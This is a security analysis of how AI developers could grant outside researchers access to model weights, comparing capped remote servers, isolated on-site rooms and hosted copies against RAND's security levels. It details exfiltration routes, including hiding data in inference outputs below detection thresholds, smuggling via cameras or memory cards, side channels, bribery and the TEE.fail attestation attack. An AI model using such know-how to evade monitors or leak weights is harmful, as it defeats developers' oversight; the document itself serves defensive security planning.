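The argument for upload limits depends on model weights being large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that a low enough limit could protect a model even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers that run it. An upload limit is also simpler to enforce than most defenses against a skilled attacker.

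The main objection to upload limits is that a popular model sends out an enormous amount of data in normal use. A commenter on *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* says that the limits make sense only if a company's normal outflow is roughly as large as its model's weights, which the commenter considers reasonably likely. Even then, a cap high enough for customers could let a thief extract the weights quickly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a thief could extract a 1 TB model in about a day by hiding it in the responses of a service that sends out about 1 TB daily.

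Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose checking the model's responses for hidden data. Software selects the words of a response using random numbers, which it generates from a starting number called a seed. A second, trusted server can use the same seed to work out which words should have been selected. An attacker who hides data in the text has to change some of those words. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, the check reduced the share of the output that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5 percent. At that rate, the one-day theft would take more than 200 days. The method is intended mainly to help developers move from SL3 to SL4.

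This check would do little to stop custom research code from leaking weights. If a researcher's program outputs weights, a second server running the same program will output the same weights, so the results will match. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for models that reveal their own weights as intended behavior.

The two camps may partly have been thinking of different servers. A server for customers has to send out a lot of text, while one for a few dozen researchers needs to send only a few megabytes a day if the analysis runs on the server. A strict cap is therefore easier to justify for research than for ordinary deployment. The exception is researchers who need raw activations in bulk, for whom the objection that a cap would harm legitimate use is correct.

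A cap does very little to protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key is 32 bytes, which would leave RAND's example server in about a third of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only that key. Checking responses has the same weakness. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports that some attacks went undetected for 250 responses because they hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token. That is enough to steal a key, though it may be too slow to steal a model. The keys should therefore stay in hardware that research code can't read.

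### Output limits in practice

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits of this kind, which the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model as part of stricter security. These "egress bandwidth controls" limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Anthropic called them preliminary and, unlike most of its other measures, experimental. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that an attacker would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

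Anthropic also reported that setting limits made its staff better at detecting attacks, because they first had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why. A developer that opened a research server would probably learn something similar.

The controls weren't designed for the laboratory's situation, though. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the standard's scope, defining them as people who have lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. An outside researcher running code on such a system seems to fit that definition. If so, Anthropic's claim to meet the standard didn't include protection against a dishonest researcher with this access.

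The company also made employees who wanted to use the weights log in with a physical security key, explain why they needed access, and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. The same protections would suit outside researchers' sessions well, because a stolen password alone would be of little use to an attacker.

Plans for later systems go further. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an attacker controls all the software. They add that the model has to be much larger than the outputs that need to leave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests giving the most capable models the strictest limits. Such a model would answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full response. A similar arrangement could let a model inside the enclave summarize experiments for outside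 researchers, although someone would have to check the summaries for accuracy.

### Flaws in machine-learning software

A cap limits how much data leaves through the research connection, but the researcher's code may be able to send data out another way. RAND's scores for attacks on flaws in the machine-learning stack are 1, 2, 4, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. These scores understate the risk here, because a researcher with permission to run code already has the foothold that other attackers must first gain.

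RAND considers this software less secure than most engineers are used to. Companies build it quickly, it depends on large amounts of outside code, and researchers kept finding serious flaws in the drivers that control graphics processors (GPUs). Several of its examples are close to the present case:

- LeftoverLocals, a flaw revealed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including model weights.
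- ShellTorch allowed attackers to run code on TorchServe, a program that serves models to users.
- A flaw in the popular Transformers library, revealed in December 2023, also let attackers run code remotely.

A researcher can introduce an attack by accident. *ModeLeak*, from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes how someone could upload a poisoned model to a public repository and wait for a company to deploy it on Google's Vertex AI platform. Once running, the model could steal the company's other models and fine-tuned adapters. Interpretability researchers routinely load models, datasets and code that other people have published. If one of those files contains an attack, the attack will run alongside the weights with the researcher's permissions.

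The danger is greatest if the research server shares a network with the servers that handle customers. An attacker could move from the research server to a customer server and hide the weights in a much larger flow of data, where the research cap wouldn't apply. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for weights to sit on dedicated machines, but the 400 KB limit covers only this one type of interface. Its SL4 benchmark applies a hardware limit to every connection. A developer at SL3 could put a hardware limit on its research server's connections without rebuilding the rest of its systems.

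Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly recommends a narrow, hardened API for anything that connects to a model, with defenses there against the theft of weights. Running arbitrary code gives researchers far broader access than a narrow API, so the limit has to be enforced outside the machine where the code runs. If software on the same machine enforced the limit, a flaw in the machine-learning stack might be enough to switch it off.

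AI has made such flaws easier to find since RAND set its scores, so a developer should use AI to search its own research software for them before opening it to outsiders.

### Services for open models

Researchers already use remote access to study open models. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University, runs large open-weight models on shared servers so that researchers can study models too big for their own machines. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers using a library called NNsight. The servers run it inside the model, and the researchers download the values they chose to save.

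The service shows that interpretability research doesn't require a local copy of the weights, but like Tinker it handles only open models. To adapt the design for a closed model, a developer would have to add an output limit and assume that some users would try to get around it.

No external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026, but Charnock and colleagues see promise in tools that would let evaluators run analyses without exposing the model, such as secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. These tools probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time. A developer could start with an output cap, which needs no new technology.

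### What the cap does to the security level

If the developer lets outsiders run arbitrary code and doesn't limit the output, anyone who controls a researcher's account can copy the weight file. This makes the connection the weakest path at SL3, because SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders and the connection gives an outsider more access than most employees should have. As with uncertified fine-tuning, it could also be the weakest path at SL2 if the account needs only a password or an API key.

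A service that only returns activations is somewhat safer, since the attacker still has to solve for the weights. Without a cap, it probably becomes the weakest path at SL3 as well. An insider could collect a full set of equations while appearing to do normal research, and only the difficulty of solving them would then protect the weights. Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from reading internals as HIGH, which fits both uncapped services.

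If the developer caps the data that can leave through the connection, the laboratory can get most of the access it wants and the developer can still claim SL3. RAND's benchmark explicitly allows this. The developer has to apply the cap to all researchers together, base it on the model's effective size, and enforce it outside the research machine. An OC3 attacker would then need years to extract the weights through the connection, which is longer than it would take to bribe an employee.

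At SL4, the capped connection becomes the weakest path. The cap would still hold, especially if it is built into hardware. But an OC4 attacker has a good chance of finding flaws in the surrounding software, and running code next to the weights gives the attacker an excellent starting point to search for keys and other ways to get the weights out. RAND's SL4 benchmark doesn't allow such code, since programs that handle the weights may output only the model's response. RAND also doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the security review that SL4 requires.

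A more restricted service might be compatible with SL4. Researchers would submit code for review, and the developer would sign it, run it on isolated hardware and return only short results. This would stretch RAND's wording, because a probe isn't a model's response, but it would serve the rule's purpose. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues rules out any connection to an outside network at SL5. Researchers could still do interpretability work, but only from a secured facility on the developer's own network.

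## Working on the developer's premises

A researcher who works on the developer's premises doesn't need an outside connection to the weights. The laboratory could send two people to the developer's offices for a month to record activations there, without sending any over the internet. The developer would then have two outsiders in the building, near its staff, screens and machines.

The effect of on-site access on security depends on where the outside researchers sit. A developer might give them desks in its office and accounts much like those of its own researchers, or it might put them in a closed room with computers that have no connection outside that room.

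### A desk in the office or an isolated room

A visitor with a staff-like account reaches the model the same way the staff do. If the developer meets SL3, nobody on the staff can read the weight file directly, so the visitor also has to use certified functions or a server with capped output. At SL2, RAND's benchmark lets the development team work with the weights directly and allows for researchers keeping untracked copies on internal servers, which a visitor with the same permissions could copy.

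The isolated room is interface alternative C in the SL3 benchmark. People can run any code on the weights and produce unlimited output, provided that the computers have no outside network connection, the developer disables external connections such as USB and Bluetooth, and guards keep storage and other electronic devices from entering or leaving. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more than the other interfaces and is harder to scale.

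Working on the developer's premises is very attractive to interpretability researchers. They can store on a local disk activations that are too large to send out under a data transfer cap, and they can change their code and rerun it within minutes.

The weights are safe in the room only because people can't carry much data without a device. Suppose someone copies weights by hand, writing one hexadecimal digit per second for eight hours a day. Each digit holds 4 bits, so a day's work yields

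28,800 digits × 4 bits = 14.4 KB

At that speed, copying a model with an effective size of 100 GB would take about 19,000 years. Copying it to a fingernail-sized memory card at 100 MB per second could take 17 minutes. Compressing the model to 100 GB first wouldn't look suspicious, because researchers often shrink models and can run any code in the room.

The thief would need a working port to use the card, but not to use a hidden camera. A large QR code holds about 3 KB, so a camera filming ten codes per second could capture 100 GB in about 39 days of recording, or sooner with several codes on the screen at once. The search at the door therefore matters more than almost anything else. RAND warns that it may become harder to ensure nobody is carrying digital technology, and watches, glasses and hearing aids already contain it.

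Honest researchers face the same limits. The 16 KB probe from the earlier example would take more than a day to copy by hand, although a finding such as "the probe is right 93 percent of the time" fits in a notebook. If researchers need charts or data for a paper, the developer has to check and export the files, and should cap those exports like any other output. The developer's staff also have to load the researchers' code and datasets, since visitors can't bring a drive.

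### The attacks that isolation stops

This table uses RAND's scores for attackers from OC1 to OC5. The last two columns are inferences about how each arrangement changes the attack.

| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | Desk with a staff-like account | Isolated room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | A stolen login may work from elsewhere | A stolen login is useless outside the room |
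| Expanding illegitimate access | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | Starts from a working internal account | Leads to no other systems |
| Digital access to isolated networks | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 | Unnecessary | The main remote route left |
| Planted devices | 2, 2, 4, 4, 4 | Many staff machines within reach | Device has to get past the search |
| Direct physical access | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 | Visitor is in the building, but not the data center | Visitor sits at a machine with the weights |
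| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | Conversations and network cables within reach | Recorder has to get past the search |
| Side-channel attacks | 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 | Visitor may get close to sensitive hardware | Visitor is next to the hardware |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Open | Open |
| Extortion | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | Open | Open |
| Candidate placement | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | Open | Open |

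Isolation works best against remote attackers. An attacker may still take control of a computer in the room, through flaws in the machine-learning software or a package containing malware that a researcher loads, but the computer has no connection through which to send the weights.

Data can leave an isolated network if something carries it out. RAND cites a report by the security company ESET on 17 families of malware that used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years, all suspected to be the work of states. Staff also connect isolated networks to the outside by accident, which one expert told RAND happened about 300 times a year on classified networks. Attackers can provoke this by disrupting an important service so that staff hurry to connect a debugging device. Visiting researchers whose computer broke with two days left in their visit would put staff under similar pressure.

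A desk at the developer's office offers none of this protection. Its greatest weakness is probably the visitor's account, because it would start attackers off inside the network, and OC3 attackers have a better than 80 percent chance of expanding illegitimate access. A visitor can also leave a rigged cable on a colleague's desk. RAND describes attackers who posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and installed devices that recorded keystrokes, and someone with a visitor's badge wouldn't need a disguise to do the same.

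A developer that meets SL3 disables USB ports for unapproved devices, searches the premises for planted devices about once a month, and keeps at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the servers. Staff also have to use their hardware security keys again after a short period, such as 60 seconds, so a recorded password isn't enough to reach the weights. These measures make planted devices much less useful, but they don't stop a visitor from using the access the developer has granted.

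### Why side channels threaten keys

Computers give off signals as they work, including radio waves, sound, heat and changes in power use. An attacker who measures them can sometimes work out what the machine is processing. According to RAND, many experts think this could never leak a whole model, because the weights are too large and the signals carry too little data.

Encryption keys are a much easier target than weights because they are much smaller. An attacker who could read 1,000 bits per second from leaking signals would need about a quarter of a second to get a 256-bit key, but 25 years to get 100 GB of weights. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room with equipment that cost $3,000, and others have identified passwords from the sound of typing recorded through a phone's microphone.

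The developer can give the isolated room its own keys, so that a key taken out of the room opens nothing elsewhere. This also guards against keys carried out in paper notes, since a 256-bit key is only 64 hexadecimal digits long and someone could copy it by hand.

RAND's SL4 benchmark guards against side channels by keeping untrusted devices out of rooms with weights and keeping the hardware away from windows and from thin walls shared with untrusted spaces. Even at SL3, a developer that hosts visitors should probably check what is on the other side of the wall of the visitors' room, since this takes little effort.

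### Bribery, extortion and planted agents

People are harder to isolate than computers. RAND scores extortion as high as bribery for every class of attacker.

RAND explains that recruiters can hide who they are and what they want, which may make those scores more plausible than if recruiters had to offer cash openly for a weight file. They might pay someone to try a "demo product" that contains malware, or approach a researcher at a conference with an academic proposal. They can also appeal to the target's beliefs, such as the belief that AI companies should be more open or that AI progress should slow down. Many outside safety researchers hold one of these views, and an attacker could present the theft to them as whistleblowing.

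Extortion can begin with a small favor. An attacker persuades someone to copy a harmless-looking file, then reveals that copying it was a serious breach and threatens to report it unless the person does more. Attackers can also threaten someone's family. States have the most power to do this, but RAND points out that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives.

Candidate placement takes longer. A state trains people and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive jobs, sometimes years before it chooses a target. Hiring criteria are similar across many organizations, so one agent can apply to several.

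Research visits could make placement easier, because the agent would need only a post at any university or evaluation company that the developer invites, rather than a job with the developer. RAND also describes organizational leverage attacks, in which an investor, for instance, promotes a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. These attacks have the same scores as placement. A developer should therefore find out who proposed the project and who is paying for it before agreeing to a visit.

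### Comparing a visitor with an employee

Some of RAND's rules are stricter for guests than for employees, though RAND doesn't directly compare visitors with employees who have the same access. At SL4, guests can never bring a phone near the network, while employees can sometimes get an exception. The SL2 benchmark calls for disabling guest accounts whenever possible.

There are good reasons for the difference. The SL3 benchmark includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights. A visitor who stays for a month would go through that screening once at most. Coworkers also know less about visitors, so they are less likely to notice a worrying change in behavior. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information, in which people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40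 percent of cases.

On the other hand, a visitor has less time to explore the developer's systems, and the staff can watch a few guests closely. The short stay helps protect the weights when the visitor works at a desk, where a thief may need weeks to find a way to them. It helps much less in the isolated room, where a thief could fill a memory card in 17 minutes.

With equal access and no extra precautions, a visitor is probably a greater risk than an employee, mainly because the developer knows less about the visitor. But a government evaluator with a security clearance could easily be safer than a new employee. The developer can narrow the gap by screening visitors as it screens staff and by having an employee sit with them, a precaution that the SL5 benchmark requires for everyone.

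### How many people should have access

Every visitor adds to the number of people an attacker could recruit. Some of RAND's experts strongly held that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts that number aggressively, for example to "the low tens". Others said such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

An invented example shows why the number matters. If each person with access has a 0.2 percent chance per year of stealing the weights, and these chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft among n people is 1 − 0.998ⁿ:

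- 20 people: 3.9 percent
- 50 people: 9.5 percent
- 100 people: 18.1 percent

If five visitors join the group of 50, and each is three times as risky as an employee, the chance of a theft rises from 9.5 to 12.2 percent. If the visitors replace five employees instead, it rises to 11.3 percent.

The SL3 benchmark falls between the two positions. It allows up to 50 people to use an isolated network with direct access to the weights, and up to 20 to copy them. A visiting team of five would take a tenth of the places on that network, and some of the developer's own researchers might have to give up theirs.

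RAND says that more restrictive interfaces can greatly ease the conflict between security and productivity. If 80 of 100 researchers can work through a capped server, only 20 need the isolated room. The same applies to visitors. A team that needs only short results should use the capped server, and the developer should keep places in the room for teams that need bulk activations or full precision.

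### What visitors can learn without taking the weights

Visitors may also learn how the developer builds its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques, methods and designs that materially improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved, about every eight months, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.

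An insight can be far smaller than a weight file. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most transformative insights, such as the attention mechanism behind the transformer design, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They consistently ranked human intelligence gathering as the most serious threat to insights, and they worried about both accidental and deliberate leaks by employees.

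The report lists 44 attack vectors. Most come from the earlier catalog for weights, but six are new:

- shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen from nearby;
- eliciting insights, for instance in conversation;
- risks from former employees;
- surveillance from outside the organization;
- surveillance from inside it;
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights.

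A visitor working on site could use several of these methods without breaking into anything, or could learn a secret by accident. The account is also a risk, because an AI coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may reveal information the visitor isn't allowed to see. When the project ends, the visitor leaves with whatever they remember, as a former employee does.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. Their main principle is compartmentalization, dividing sensitive information so that few people know all of it. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification, separate network segments and measures against insiders. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities and restrictions on travel and remote work.

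A developer can aim for different security levels for its weights and its insights, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, so it should assess a visit separately against each. Giving a visitor a desk in an open-plan office and an account with broad access is probably incompatible with ISL3, the first insight level meant to withstand insiders. The developer could seat the visitor away from its research teams and remove access to internal chat, documents and coding tools. Most outside projects could go ahead without that access.

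The isolated room hides the developer's conversations and training code but not the model, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to create them. Memorizing or writing things down is far too slow a way to steal weights, but a researcher could steal an idea that way. A developer worried about revealing its architecture may therefore reasonably prefer a remote service with a few certified functions, even if the room protects the weights better.

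### Terms for a visit

Developers have little public experience to draw on. No external white-box pilot had been run on a closed model by January 2026, so any earlier visits must have offered less than white-box access. OpenAI's stated policy in October 2023 was to give outsiders access to its most capable models through an API. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes the company's reason, which was to keep control of "the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information", and so to protect insights as well as weights.

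A developer at SL3 could base its terms for visitors on the rules that RAND recommends for staff:

- The visitor has a concrete need for this kind of access, which expires unless the developer renews it.
- The visitor passes the same background check and screening as an employee with access to weights.
- Security staff review sensitive actions before they take place, and at least two people approve changes to sensitive code.
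- The visitor knows that the developer monitors work with the weights and signs a statement about the consequences of a breach.

A developer that gives an outside researcher a desk should also provide a laptop that stays in the building. Attackers can reach devices more easily in homes and hotel rooms than in a guarded office, and RAND scores that kind of attack 3 for OC3 and 4 for OC4.

Most of these terms place little burden on researchers beyond the time needed for screening. The exception is security reviews, which RAND accepts may cause significant delays. A developer could review the whole project before the visit and then let the team work freely in the isolated room, where code has no connection to the outside.

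### The level at which each arrangement becomes the weakest path

A visiting researcher with a desk and a staff-like account becomes the weakest path to the model weights at SL3. An OC3 attacker can recruit the visitor through bribery, or the visitor may be willing anyway, and the attacker then has a working account inside the network. Screening and restricted interfaces can reduce the risk to roughly that of a new employee, and the developer can then still claim SL3. The account matters less at SL2, where the developer hasn't promised to withstand insiders and an OC2 attacker has little chance of bribing anyone. The visitor's login is also no easier to steal than an employee's if both use the same kind of hardware key.

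The isolated room is compatible with SL3 if the developer searches visitors properly and stays within the limit of 50 people. RAND allows this design at SL3, and a criminal group would have to both recruit someone with access and get a device past the guards.

At SL4, the room becomes the weakest path, most likely through a visitor whom a state has bribed or coerced. OC4 attackers score 4 for both bribery and coercion, compared with 3 for placing an agent and 2 for side channels or for reaching an isolated network digitally. They also have espionage professionals who can supply a well-hidden memory card or camera. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, third parties never get access to the weights or to the protected systems that hold them. This rules out the room for outsiders, and also a desk if the visitor's account can reach those systems.

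## Copying the weights to an outside institution

The developer could also send the laboratory a copy of the model to run on its own machines. Researchers could then record as many activations as their disks can hold, repeat an experiment years later and keep their test questions secret from the developer. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as including full access to the weights, along with the model's architecture, training data and development documents.

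When a developer copies the weights to an outside institution, it sends them past its own defenses, which an attacker would have to get them past in the other arrangements. One copy contains all of the weights, as much data as could leave in 100 years at the SL3 limit of 1 percent per year.

### The weaker host sets the level

A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can target the least secure one, however well the others are protected. RAND makes this point about copies within a single organization, but it also applies when two organizations hold copies. If a developer that meets SL4 gives a copy to a university that meets SL1, the developer can claim only SL1 for that model.

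In an invented example, thieves have a 5 percent chance per year of stealing the weights from the developer and a 20 percent chance of stealing them from a university that holds a copy. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24 percent. Halving the university's risk lowers the total to 14.5 percent, but halving the developer's lowers it only to 22 percent, so the developer could spend heavily on securing its own data center with little effect on the total.

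All 38 of RAND's attack vectors also apply to an outside institution that holds a copy of the weights. RAND's scores for them assume a victim with SL1 protections, which probably describes a university department better than a frontier developer. Attackers don't need research access to the model. They can steal an employee's login or bribe someone at the institution, as they could at the developer, but without facing the protections the developer has added beyond SL1.

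Few outside institutions could quickly match the developer's security. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the organization's staff, whichever is larger. An evaluation company with 40 employees would need 24 security specialists, and at SL4 it would need about 100. A government institute with classified facilities is the most likely exception, and it could even be more secure than the developer. The weights would then be about as secure as they are at the developer, although the extra copy would still add some risk.

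### Extra copies, vendors and traveling laptops

Three attack vectors in the catalog seem to describe a copy of the weights held elsewhere. The scores come from Nevo and colleagues, and the last column is an inference.

| Attack vector | Scores, OC1 to OC5 | What RAND means by it | How it applies to a host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional copies | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | Copies with weaker protection than the main one | The host's copy, and every copy made from it |
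| Vendors with access to information | 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Outside companies that can see sensitive data | The host itself, and the host's own suppliers |
| Devices in other locations | 1, 1, 3, 4, 5 | Staff laptops and phones away from the office | A second group of staff who travel with their devices |

RAND's category of additional copies is the closest match to copying the weights to an outside institution. It includes deliberate copies, such as backups, and forgotten ones, such as files left over from training. RAND's examples include a stolen laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members, and backups of Uber's user data that attackers found in a less secure testing environment.

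Copies of the weights would tend to multiply at a university in the same way. The storage system might back them up every night. A researcher who fully fine-tunes the model and saves ten versions creates ten more files, each nearly as valuable to a thief as the original. The developer may have no way of knowing about any copy beyond the one it approved.

The vendor scores are probably too low for a host, because few vendors hold anything as valuable as a complete set of weights. RAND warns that attackers can get an organization's data from a vendor even if the vendor's network is completely separate. In one example, attackers used a login stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US government's personnel office. A university also has its own vendors, such as the company that maintains its storage, and the developer may not know about them.

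RAND's examples of the third vector include a NASA employee whom US border officers detained and pressured into letting them search a work phone. Despite its name, the vector isn't about second sites. Academics travel often, and a laptop that can log in to the machine with the weights is a useful target even if it holds no weights.

### What RAND's benchmarks allow

RAND's benchmarks restrict copying from the lowest level upward:

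- **SL1** expects employees to keep sensitive data on the organization's own devices, networks and cloud accounts. A copy at a university breaks this rule on a literal reading, though a developer might argue that a partner under contract counts as internal.
- **SL2** allows weights only on servers with access control and encryption. Nobody may turn them into an ordinary file on an arbitrary file system, which is the form in which researchers usually load a model.
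- **SL3** extends its ban on reading the weights directly to every copy. Its requirement for dedicated machines also rules out the computing clusters that many university departments share.
- **SL4** bars third parties altogether, which rules out hosts as well as visitors.

SL3 allows full copies if several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each one and fix the number of copies in advance. RAND's examples are setting up a new data center and duplicating a model for customers. The new copies have to stay within the developer's access control system, so a university copy would qualify only if the developer controlled who could use it and how. The university's server would then effectively be part of the developer's network, which would remove much of the independence that made a copy attractive.

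SL3 also prohibits giving any third-party service access to the weights. Yet RAND expects developers to protect five environments, one of which is on-premises deployment by a separate organization. The detailed SL5 benchmark offers a way to reconcile the two. At that level, RAND expects on-premises copies to sit inside the same specialized hardware that would restrict fine-tuning. This hardware would be modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without revealing them, so the host could run the AI model without having access to its weights.

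RAND expects sealed devices at SL5 but doesn't describe an equivalent for SL3 or SL4. SL5 includes every SL4 measure, so a strict reading of SL4's ban on third parties would also forbid those devices. The most sensible interpretation is that another organization may house a sealed device but may not open or administer it. An ordinary copy of the weights doesn't meet that condition at any level.

### Leaks by approved recipients

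Meta tried a lightly controlled version of this arrangement in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. Meta's license forbade recipients from sharing the files, but enforcing it could not undo the leak.

The 2024 leak of a Mistral model also came from outside the developer. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. These leaks show that one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make a model's weights public. But both companies had shared their models fairly widely, so we can't infer from the leaks how likely a single university under a strict contract would be to lose its copy.

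A contract with a university gives the developer somewhat more control than a public release would, because the contract can require the university to delete the model when the project ends. But the developer can't easily check that the university has deleted every backup and fine-tuned version.

### Running weights that the host cannot read

The best version of the proposal tries to solve this by giving the host only encrypted weights. It uses confidential computing, which creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor that the rest of the machine can't read. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that such an environment can hide a computation from the cloud company whose machine runs it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported using the technology to protect weights, although in 2024 they considered the versions for graphics processors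 immature.

The developer has to know that a real protected environment is running the right program before it unlocks the weights. It finds out through remote attestation, which works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the processor's signatures.
2. The host loads a program that the developer has approved. The processor calculates the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
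3. The developer sends a fresh random number so that the host can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint, the random number, its security-update status and a new public key. The secret half of that new key never leaves the protected environment.
5. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. It also checks a similar report from the graphics processor that will run the model.
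6. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it. Only the protected environment can decrypt it.

RAND's SL4 conditions are slightly stricter. The protected environment has to generate the key that encrypts the stored weights, and that key has to stay inside the environment. The developer would send the weights over an encrypted connection, and the environment would then encrypt them with that key.

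If the hardware works as intended, it protects against a dishonest system administrator, a hacker who has taken over the operating system and someone who steals the disks. It also protects the weights in forgotten backups, which contain only encrypted data. The developer can withdraw the copy by requiring a new attestation every week and refusing to send the next key when the project ends.

The approved program can still leak the weights if it lets researchers run any code they like, because that code can read the weights and print them. The developer would struggle to enforce an output cap from outside because the host owns the network. It would therefore have to limit researchers to certified functions, much as it would over a remote connection. The laboratory that wanted activations would then gain little from having the machine in its own building.

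Evaluators who only need to query the model could gain more. They could inspect the approved program to check that it doesn't send their test questions to the developer, so each side could keep its secrets from the other.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that undermined the attestation process. They placed a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard and recorded the data passing through (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). An earlier estimate had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

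The attacked processors encrypt everything they write to memory, but writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted text. An observer can't read the data but can see when it repeats, which is enough to steal a signing key. When the processor signs a report, it splits a secret number into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table it has just written to memory. The attacker records the encrypted form of every entry and then watches which entries the processor reads. If each piece is 4 bits long, for example, the table has 16 entries, and 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number. The attacker can then calculate the key from that number and the signature.

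Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key in this way from a single signing operation, on a machine with every security update installed. With that key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer appear to be a genuine protected environment. They also passed Nvidia's check for graphics processors by presenting a report from a different computer. This let them run work on an unprotected machine without compromising the graphics processor itself.

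The damage extends beyond attestation. The researchers also took a secret key out of a protected program and extracted signing keys from a protected environment on AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature meant to stop this type of attack. A key that unlocks model weights could be exposed in the same way if the processor handles it in memory.

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that physical attacks are out of scope for its product and that the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position, as Intel did after two similar attacks on older memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

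The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used TEE.fail, and said software countermeasures would probably be expensive. To use TEE.fail, an attacker needs physical access to the server and control of the kernel, the core of its operating system. But some other attacks on this hardware don't require physical access. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack that used only software to defeat one of AMD's protections, and HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory.

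### Why the host's control of the machine matters

The chipmakers' position is reasonable for a guarded data center. If the developer runs confidential computing on its own servers, an outsider has to break in before reaching the memory, so the hardware adds to the protection that physical security already provides. At a university, the developer is relying on the hardware to protect the weights from people with physical access to the servers. Chuang and colleagues point to the same gap in other uses of the technology, where many customers choose the hardware because they don't want to trust the operator, even though chipmakers expect the operator to provide physical security.

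A host employee already has much of what the attack requires. System administrators control the operating system, and they replace faulty memory as part of their normal work. Schneier says the attack takes three minutes, so one could do it during routine maintenance.

RAND's score for direct physical access, which is 3 for OC3, is a better guide here than its scores for penetrating physical hardware security. Those are 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5, which would make that attack relevant only from SL4. But RAND based them on targets with hardware built to resist physical attack, and AMD and Intel say that their server environments aren't meant to resist it. Even the score for direct physical access is probably too low for someone who works in the building, because it includes the difficulty of getting in.

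An attacker might not need to visit the university. They could buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to forge attestation reports from an unprotected machine. If they also stole the login the university uses to request decryption keys, the developer's system might send them everything they need to decrypt the weights.

The developer can block this route by keeping a list of the individual processors it trusts and refusing to send keys to any others. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects are adding such lists, along with checks that a machine is in a secure location. The attacker would then have to reach a listed server, which the developer could make harder by supplying the server itself, putting it in a locked cage that no host employee can open alone, and having its own staff do the repairs. The developer would then again be responsible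 for guarding the copy, even though it would be in the university's building.

### The level at which a copy becomes the weakest path

A plain copy becomes the weakest path at the first security level that the host doesn't meet. For a typical university department, that is probably SL2. It could be SL1 at a careless host, because additional copies already score 2 for amateurs. A well-protected institute might keep a plain copy secure enough for SL2, but not for SL3, which has to withstand insiders. The researchers there can read the weight file, so any of them could copy it, and better security at the host can't prevent that while they keep direct access.

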